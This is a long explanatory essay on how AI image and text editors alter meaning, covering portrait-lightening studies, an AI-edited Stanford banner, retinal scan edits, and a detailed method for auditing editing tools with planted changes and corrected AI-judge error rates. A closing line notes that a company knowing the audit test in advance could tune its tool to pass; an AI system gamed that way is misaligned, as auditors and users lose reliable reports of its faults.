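An invented face can cause harm long before a trial. If police sharpen a blurred face and run it through facial recognition, the program compares the invented features with photos of real people and may return someone who only resembles the invented face. Given PULSE's version of Obama, it would probably have returned a list of white men. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition. The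 article doesn't attribute the arrests to enhancement, but it warns that people tend to trust a match from a poor image once AI has processed it.

Using these tools to remove a mask from a face is even worse. A blurred photo records at least a little about every feature, but a photo of a masked face records nothing about the mouth or chin, and a great many people could have the same eyes and forehead. The tool will still return one complete face, and anyone who shares it could put a stranger in danger.

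### Portraits that change with the request

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether image-editing models with downloadable weights change a person's appearance when the request doesn't mention it. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They had three models edit each portrait with 20 instructions, which produced 5,040 edited pictures.

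The instructions went beyond simple enhancement. Ten gave the person a new occupation, such as chief executive, soldier or cleaner. Most of the others added a vulnerable situation or condition, such as using a wheelchair or receiving food aid. None included a change to race, gender or skin tone.

Two AI judges compared each edited picture with the original. They judged that skin was lighter in 62 to 71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75% for pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The judges also found that race appeared to change in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

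Part of the lightening may have nothing to do with race. An editor that turns someone into a chief executive may also add bright office lighting, which would help explain why even white people came out lighter so often. People with pale skin also have less room to become lighter, so an editor that treated everyone equally might still lighten a different percentage of each group. Neither point explains why an edit would change an Indian person's apparent race.

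Seo and colleagues checked the judges by having 30 people rate 1,000 of the pictures, with three people rating each one. The table compares the average scores for the 500 pictures that came from the main experiment. On the skin scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. On the other scale, 5 means the editor fully carried out the request.

| Editor | Skin, AI judges | Skin, people | Request, AI judges | Request, people |
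|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 | 4.63 | 3.86 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 | 4.60 | 4.12 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 | 3.90 | 2.97 |

Human raters saw only about a third as much lightening as the judges did. A count based on human ratings might come out well below 62 to 71%, so those percentages shouldn't be quoted as if viewers had noticed every change. The human raters confirmed the more important finding, that the change in skin tone differed by racial group. They also rated the editors lower than the judges did on how well they carried out the requests.

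Each racial group included only 12 portraits, so one oddly lit photo can affect 60 of its group's 720 results. Seo and colleagues rightly present the study as a diagnostic test, not an estimate of how often editors lighten people's skin in everyday use.

As a simple remedy, they also had a vision-language model describe seven visible features of the original, including skin tone, nose and hair, and they put this description before the instruction. They analysed the effect on FLUX.2-dev, which had changed apparent race the most. On a five-point scale, the race-change score fell by 1.48 for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people.

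These reductions look too large. FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score was 1.62 before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. Yet the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. Seo and colleagues may have calculated them from pictures that had changed more than usual. The remedy probably helps, since it names the features to preserve, but its benefit for an ordinary portrait is likely smaller than these figures suggest.

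### The Stanford banner

In September 2026, students at Stanford University noticed something wrong with a banner in a student housing centre that showed students at a 2024 Lunar New Year dinner. Xu (2026), in *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy*, reports that the university's housing and dining department had used generative AI to put the students in Stanford merchandise. The edit also slimmed two students' faces and changed a third student's race, gender and whole appearance.

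The tool replaced the third student, a Hispanic man named Billy Ramirez, with a Black woman who doesn't exist, according to ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026). Ramirez at first thought it might have merged him with the man in the middle. He found the change funny and then upsetting, and told a student newspaper that he felt "silenced and erased".

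Stanford hasn't said what the staff asked the tool to do. They may have asked only for Stanford sweatshirts, in which case the tool replaced a student without being asked and nobody carefully compared the result with the original. Or someone may have asked for a different group of students. Either way, the edited image would give the public the same false impression of who was at the dinner.

The slimmer faces are easier to miss than the replacement. A friend of Ramirez's would notice that he was missing, but a colleague checking the banner for spelling mistakes might not know any of the students. Under the French and Norwegian advertising laws, whether the slimming needs a label depends on whether the law covers the face, but Stanford's own policy prohibits using AI to alter pictures of its people or events at all. The university acknowledged that both the edit and the lack of disclosure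 broke this rule.

Applicants look at university photos to see who studies there, so an invented Black student in the banner misleads them about how many Black students Stanford has, though someone could defend the banner as decoration. Xu notes that the Black share of Stanford's new undergraduates had recently fallen from 7% to 5.8%.

### Scans that no longer show the same eye

Viewers can often tell when a familiar face looks wrong, but few could do the same with a cross-sectional scan of a retina, even their own. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) tests AI edits of such scans from people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The edits are meant to show, for example, what a patient's eye would look like if the disease got worse. They change content on request rather than enhance the image, but they should leave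 everything unrelated to the disease the same.

The researchers used 43,165 scans from 6,157 eyes to train and test three methods:

- SDEdit adds random noise to the scan, which destroys fine detail, and then removes the noise while following a description of the new scan. A strength setting controls how much of the original it destroys.
- Prompt-to-Prompt reconstructs the original from noise and reuses parts of that process while generating the new version.
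- InstructPix2Pix learns from real pairs of scans that show the same eye at different times.

Four clinically trained readers then judged whether both scans in a pair came from the same eye. Each reader saw 60 pairs for each method and 60 pairs of real scans, without knowing which method had produced an edit. The researchers had chosen one version of SDEdit only for realism and successful editing, and readers judged its edited scans to show a different eye more often than the same eye. With the other two methods, readers did about as well as with real pairs.

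The edited scans all looked realistic, so realism did not show whether they still depicted the patient's eye. Tests with a separate program that checks whether two scans match revealed the same weakness, and showed that even minor edits could remove much of what identifies an eye. Using a lower strength for SDEdit preserved much more of this identifying detail and barely reduced realism or editing success, so developers can avoid the worst losses if they measure them.

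The features that identify an eye include its blood vessels and the thickness of its retinal layers. Some of these also matter to doctors. If an edited scan showed a thinner layer because the model had made the eye look more typical, a doctor could mistake the thinning for a predicted effect of the disease.

Some generative enhancers work much like SDEdit, adding a little noise and letting a model fill in cleaner detail. The finding is therefore a reasonable warning for anyone who wants to sharpen medical scans, although the study didn't test sharpening. Typical-looking guesses are also a poor fit for scans, because doctors order scans to find out where a patient isn't typical.

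### When invented detail does no harm

Enhancement is still useful when the added detail doesn't have to be accurate. Many video games render a small image and use AI to enlarge it, so that they run smoothly on cheaper hardware. The model may get the veins on a leaf wrong, but the leaf was never real and the player only wants the forest to look good. Someone who enlarges a holiday photo of the sea to hang on a wall needn't worry about the exact shape of the waves either.

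A restored wedding photo is a slightly harder case. If the tool invents the pattern of the bride's lace, the family loses nothing, and a sharp print may please them much more than a blurred one. If it also changes her nose, her children will notice and can reject the result, but her great-grandchildren may accept it as her face, especially if nobody has kept the blurred original.

Whether the added detail matters therefore depends on whether anyone will draw a conclusion from it. News organisations have to assume that somebody will, which is why World Press Photo bans AI enlargement and why a reporter shouldn't "sharpen" a campaign photo with ChatGPT. A family enhancing a picture for an album usually doesn't have to assume this, though the picture may turn up years later in a newspaper or a court file.

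The purpose can change from one video call to the next. On a slow connection, software that sharpens a grainy face makes a chat with a friend more pleasant, and it hardly matters if the software invents skin texture. If the next call is to a doctor about a mole, the patient should turn the sharpening off.

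## How to audit an AI editing tool

An audit estimates how often an editing tool changes the meaning of what people give it, and compares that rate with a limit set beforehand. At Joshua Puloka's trial, the defence had no such estimate for the software that had enhanced its video.

### The promise and the sample

The claim "preserves your meaning" is too vague to test. "Corrects grammar only" is much easier to test, because a change in any layer of meaning, from facts to tone, violates it. The claim for a tool that turns hospital letters into plain English should be narrower. The tool has to change the vocabulary and probably the tone, but it must not change the dose, the exceptions or how sure the doctor sounds.

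An auditor has to decide how to score ambiguous cases before seeing what the tool does with them. For example, "The nurses complaint went nowhere" lacks an apostrophe, and its correct position depends on whether one nurse complained or several. An auditor could reasonably fail a tool that guesses without saying so and pass one that asks the user.

The auditor should sample edits from real use and report the results for each kind of use separately. A tool may handle emails well and lab reports badly, and if lab reports are only 2% of its work, the average will hide the problem.

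An AI tool's effects can also differ between groups of users. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers rated how confident each writer seemed on a 100-point scale. Writers who seemed unconfident without AI (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points with it, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. A test on confident, fluent writers would have missed most of the effect.

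An auditor needs to sample extra edits from small groups, or the results for those groups will be too noisy to use. A balanced sample, like the 84 portraits that Seo and colleagues chose, is good for comparing groups but gives the wrong overall failure rate unless the auditor weights each group by its share of users. If a tool fails on 20% of edits for a tenth of its users and 5% for everyone else, its overall failure rate is 6.5%, but an unweighted sample split equally between the two groups would give 12.5%.

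### What human editors do to the same originals

An audit also needs the controlled human comparison that the study of certainty lacked. Paid copy editors should edit the same originals as the AI tool, under the same instruction, and raters shouldn't know whose version they are reading. Abdulhai and colleagues used the students' own revisions for comparison, but these are a weaker baseline because authors, unlike copy editors, are free to change the argument.

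Editing companies already hold records that could be used to measure how often human editors change meaning. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, each paired with a version that a native speaker had edited for a commercial service. The service instructs editors, in its 25-page guidelines, to preserve the author's meaning. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the editors made a median of 196 edits per document but changed the median length by only 6.5 words. They were studying AI detectors, so they didn't check whether the editors had followed the guidelines. An auditor could estimate that rate with fairly little work by running a meaning check on the pairs from before ChatGPT.

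Human editors also leave more text unchanged than language models do, and each unnecessary rewrite risks losing a hedge. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that people revising draft translations changed 52.2% of the segments, while the language models it tested changed 87 to 99%.

The copy editors' pay should depend on the result, because otherwise they could return the text unchanged. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that rewarded people for revising an abstract only if at least two reviewers accepted the revision after comparing it with the original. It also reports that AI editors improved the weakest abstracts and made strong ones worse on measures of writing quality. Any editing would produce part of this pattern, since an abstract with an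 unusually high score has more room to fall, but the pattern is still a good reason to report results for strong and weak originals separately.

### Tests with known answers

Auditors should test an AI judge on edits with known answers before using it on the real sample. They can start with faithful edits and plant one change in each, such as replacing "may" with "will" or removing the mention of a nurse. Each layer the promise covers needs its own planted changes, because a judge can be excellent at catching changed numbers but poor at catching changed hedges. Auditors should also reword the surrounding text as heavily as the tool would, since the judges in the Semantic Audit missed far more changes in full rewrites.

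The test also needs faithful edits that look suspicious, which the Semantic Audit lacked. Kaliutau recommends controls that resemble the valid rewrites a system is supposed to accept. Edit B of the drug sentence would work well, as would changing "12 of the 40 patients" to "30% of the 40 patients". At least two people should agree that each control is faithful, because a judge that correctly rejects an unfaithful control will look too strict.

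For whole documents, an auditor can ask the tool to make a change and then reverse it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models this way on documents from 52 fields. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect tool would return the original ledger. After ten of these round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

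The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. General similarity measures, including an AI judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

Round trips, in which a tool is asked to make an edit and then reverse it, can't test a grammar checker, because users don't ask for mistakes to be put back. They are better for showing how damage builds up. GPT-5's score fell from 91.5 after one round trip to 48.3 after ten, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1 to 64.1. An audit should run a tool on the same document many times if its users do.

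### Raters and their disagreements

The right rater depends on the question. An author can say whether an edit still expresses what they meant. Ordinary readers can report what they would believe after reading the text, if they see only one version. Only an expert will notice when an edit changes "top normal" to "normal".

For a portrait, people who know the face are the best judges of likeness, as in the study by Ren and colleagues. But someone who was present when a photo was taken may compare the edited version with their memory instead of the camera file. A participant in *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) preferred an AI-edited photo of birthday balloons because it matched the scene they remembered, even though the tool had misspelled "Birthday". Although that person is the best judge of their own album, they would be a poor judge of a news photo.

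A single combined result hides how much raters disagree. If five people judge an edit, a vote of three to two and a vote of five to zero both count as "changed", so the auditor should publish the split. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked at 400 messages describing changes to software, which six people rated from 0 to 4. For nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

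AI judges can look better than people on disputed items because researchers often compare the judge with the group's median rating, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare people with one another. He et al. instead hold out one person at a time, compare that person with the median of the rest, and report the results by level of agreement. On this fairer comparison, the best judges from three earlier studies all scored below the human level overall.

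Raters disagree in some cases because the instructions are ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the task. If half the raters think "grammar only" allows a smoother word order, the auditor needs a clearer statement of what the tool may change before hiring more raters.

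### Setting the limit

The probability of a changed meaning at which an edit is sent to a person should depend on what each kind of error costs. Suppose checking an edit takes £1 of someone's time, and a missed change in a patient leaflet costs £50 on average. If the person always catches the change, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a change is above 1/50, or 2%. For a party invitation, where a miss might cost £2, the limit is 50%.

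These limits only work if the judge's probabilities are accurate, so about 2% of the edits it rates at 2% should actually change the meaning. Under the EU's case-by-case assessment, a provider has to choose for itself how much weight to give each kind of error, and it should publish those weights.

The tool as a whole also needs a pass mark. The copy editors' error rate is a sensible starting point, with a stricter limit for errors that could injure someone.

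### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of edits that an AI judge flags isn't the share that changed meaning, because the judge misses some changes and raises some false alarms. Two figures describe these errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of changed edits that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of faithful edits that the judge passes.

The planted changes give an estimate of sensitivity, and the faithful paraphrases give an estimate of specificity. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 then corrects the flagged rate:

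True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 120 of 1,000 edits, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of edits that changed meaning is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If 93 edits changed meaning, the judge would correctly flag about 75 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 907, or about 45, which adds up to the 120 it flagged.

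The answer depends heavily on the judge's error rates. The intervals below assume the auditor measured those rates on 200 changed and 200 faithful edits.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% | 4.7% to 13.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% | 0% to 9.3% |
| 0.21 | 0.95 | 44% | 21% to 66% |

All three rows start from the same 120 flags. The sensitivity of 0.21 is realistic, since Gemma caught only 16 of 77 planted changes in full rewrites when it had no checklist. A company using a judge like that could report a 12% error rate when the true rate was nearly four times as high.

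The intervals come from a formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If F is the flagged rate, T the estimated true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the standard error is:

SE = √[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of edits in the sample, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faithful and changed edits in the judge's test. The interval is T ± 1.96 × SE, cut off at 0% and 100%. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small-sample adjustment, which moves the first interval slightly, to between 4.2% and 13.6%.

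In the first row, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, because most edits are faithful and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. Testing the judge on 320 faithful and 80 changed edits, instead of 200 of each, would reduce the margin from 4.6 to 4.1 points without adding to the total.

An auditor should also consider doing without the judge. If people labelled 400 randomly chosen real edits and found the same 9.3%, the margin of error would be only 2.9 points. The judge is worthwhile when the auditor can reuse one test of the judge, for example to check a tool every month. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one test can in principle serve for several models, as long as the judge makes the same errors on each. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up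 to little more than 1, because such a judge flags changed and faithful edits at almost the same rate.

The correction assumes that the judge does as well on real edits as in its test. The test can contain a much larger share of meaning-changing edits than real use does, but those changes must be as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted changes are too obvious, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the estimated error rate too low.

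Edits from the same document also tend to go wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and recalculating the estimate each time.

A low flagged rate isn't reassuring by itself, because it can mean either that the tool rarely changes meaning or that the judge misses the changes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in AI agents that handle transactions.

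### When an edit should have changed more

A tool can also change too little. Suppose an author corrects the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, and the paper elsewhere calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" and mentions "a few hundred items". Those descriptions are now wrong, but a checker that compares each sentence with the original will approve them because they haven't changed.

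*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, May 2026) measures this failure with that example and 121 others. A program generates each research paper from a list of linked facts, so Kruthof knows which sentences depend on which fact. A language model then rewrites the sentences to sound more natural. An AI editor receives the paper with an instruction to change one fact. Its main score is the share of dependent sentences it updates correctly, and a separate score counts damage to unrelated sentences.

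About two thirds of the 1,907 dependent sentences repeat the number, and the editors updated nearly all of these. On the 461 hard cases, which describe the fact indirectly, the five systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest but still missed about three in ten. Its score fell to 0.555 when it had to write a plan before editing.

The scores rely heavily on an AI judge. Matching words alone would have credited the best system with 30 of the 461 hard cases, and the judge accepted another 295. The judge agreed well with an independent person (0.87, where 1 is perfect), but this was checked on only 30 hard cases. The papers are also artificial, although the problem does occur in real ones. An AI classifier found descriptions that depend on a number in 74 of 199 recent papers on language technology.

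Kruthof also ran fake editors that returned the paper unchanged, returned an empty page, or added hedges, to make sure none could score well. Every audit should include this step, since it takes an afternoon and can expose a useless metric.

This failure puts the user's instructions in conflict. A tool told to change one number and nothing else should leave "a few hundred items" alone, but the author would want to know about it. The best response is to make the requested change and point out the sentences that may now be wrong.

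### Safeguards inside the tool

An audit finds errors after the fact, while a good interface can stop some of them from reaching a reader.

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible differences | Light edits, where a lost "may" stands out | A full rewrite marks nearly everything |
| Protected spans | Quotations, names, doses and other numbers | The surrounding words can still change |
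| Smaller edits | Letting the user judge each change | Dependent sentences go out of date |
| Specific warnings | Lost hedges, altered faces | People ignore them after too many false alarms |
| Retained original | Checking anything later | Someone has to store private drafts |

Most diff tools compare strings of characters or words. Lan and colleagues contrast this with aligning whole phrases, which shows more clearly what an edit removed, replaced or added. Moved text is especially hard to track. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's history, treats a cut-and-pasted sentence as a deletion and an insertion, so it no longer links the sentence to its earlier versions.

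Keeping a span of text unchanged is technically easy. In the Semantic Audit, Kaliutau used a script to confirm that the rewriting model had copied the edited sentence exactly in all 80 passages. But protecting the words "The effect may persist" doesn't help much to preserve their meaning if the tool adds "and in practice it always does".

Models don't always make smaller, seemingly safer edits when they can. Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which would have let them change only the relevant lines. The models often rewrote whole files anyway, and all four did worse than they had without the tools. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The setup was basic, so a better one might help.

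General warnings seem to help very little. The study of British writers tested notices such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" in a follow-up with 669 writers. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

Warnings attached to a particular edit have worked better. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that marks suggestions containing new information and offers search queries for checking them. The checking step led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits, and a later review of the AI's contributions found up to 73% of inaccurate edits. A simpler program could flag lost hedges by checking whether words such as "may" and "some" disappeared in the edit. For portraits, a program could compare the faces before and after the edit and show them side by side if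 their similarity was low.

Developers can also change what the model produces, but users may like the results less. In the British study, generating several paragraphs and choosing the one closest to the writer's own stance reduced the exaggeration of political views by 54.6%. It also reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Similarly, when Seo and colleagues added a description of a person's features to editing instructions, the score for carrying out the request fell by 0.43 on a five-point scale. A company that measures only satisfaction has little reason to adopt either method.

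A good minimum for a writing tool would be to keep the original text, prevent changes to quotations and numbers, and highlight any hedges it changes, none of which requires a better model.

### Whether users notice

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One person, for example, replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". But people can spot a false detail about their own lives more easily than a missing "probably".

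Writers often don't examine AI suggestions closely. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) mostly accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them, and one described the suggestions as "more like a default".

People accept fewer flawed AI suggestions when they have to explain their choices. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a theory with invented references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. Both groups accepted most of the sound suggestions (81% and 86%), so the second group wasn't just more suspicious of everything.

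Even after writing down a reason, people still accepted 41% of the bad advice, and many of their reasons were superficial. Few people would tolerate giving a reason for every comma change, so a tool could ask for one only when an edit changes a number, a hedge or a negation.

Viewers are poor at detecting AI edits in photos. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) asked 153 people whether single photos were real or AI-edited, with no time limit. They were right about 71.6% of the real photos and 63.8% of the edited ones. When the researchers restored the original pixels around each edit, accuracy fell to 56.2%, not far above guessing. A user who has the original photo, which these people didn't, should do better, and this is another reason for tools to show both versions.

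To find out which edits people miss, an auditor could copy the design of *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026). The study showed 59 people pictures with small or large edits, either plausible or implausible, and tracked their gaze to distinguish looking at an edit from recognising it.

### The author's consent

Someone could object that much of this is unnecessary, because an author who reads an edit and accepts it has adopted the words, just as a minister adopts a speech that an aide wrote. On this view, the edited version is what the author says, even if the draft said something different.

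The British writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Warnings made no difference, so some may have knowingly accepted a little exaggeration in return for clearer prose.

But the same writers disliked AI making their political views seem more extreme, rating this 35 out of 100 for acceptability. Readers found that the AI's paragraphs did this. Writers who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still not notice that it exaggerated a particular paragraph, and they can't agree to a change they haven't noticed. An auditor can find out whether they accept the change by showing them the old and new phrases together and asking which they want.

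An author also can't consent for other people. In a game with real money, readers trusted AI-assisted writers with 1.56p more of a 20p stake than unassisted ones, and with 2.49p more when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Those readers hadn't agreed to the edits, and neither has a patient whose scan report loses a hedge or a witness whose words a reporter has polished.

An audit should report separately how often the tool changed the meaning and how often authors kept those changes after seeing them. An author's consent matters for deciding who is to blame for an edit, but it doesn't change whether the tool did only what it was advertised to do. A grammar checker that improves the argument has gone beyond correcting grammar, even if the author is happy with the result.

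### Private drafts

Privacy makes a realistic sample hard to collect. The sample has to include love letters, medical notes and complaints about the boss, and the people who wrote them have good reason to keep them from an auditor. Asking for volunteers solves the consent problem but skews the sample, because people with the most sensitive drafts are the least likely to volunteer.

An auditor can avoid private drafts by using artificial documents, as Kruthof did, or real public ones, as Laban, Schnabel and Neville did. Neither kind of document shows how often a tool fails in everyday use. A company could instead run the judge on users' devices, with their permission, and collect only the counts. The auditor would then have to trust the judge without reading the edits, so correcting for its errors would matter even more.

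The most practical audit probably combines three sources of evidence. Public and artificial documents can show which kinds of meaning a tool damages, a smaller set of donated drafts can show how often it happens, and counts from users' devices can show whether a new version is worse. The outside auditor should supply the planted changes and keep them secret, because a company that knows the test in advance can tune its tool to pass.
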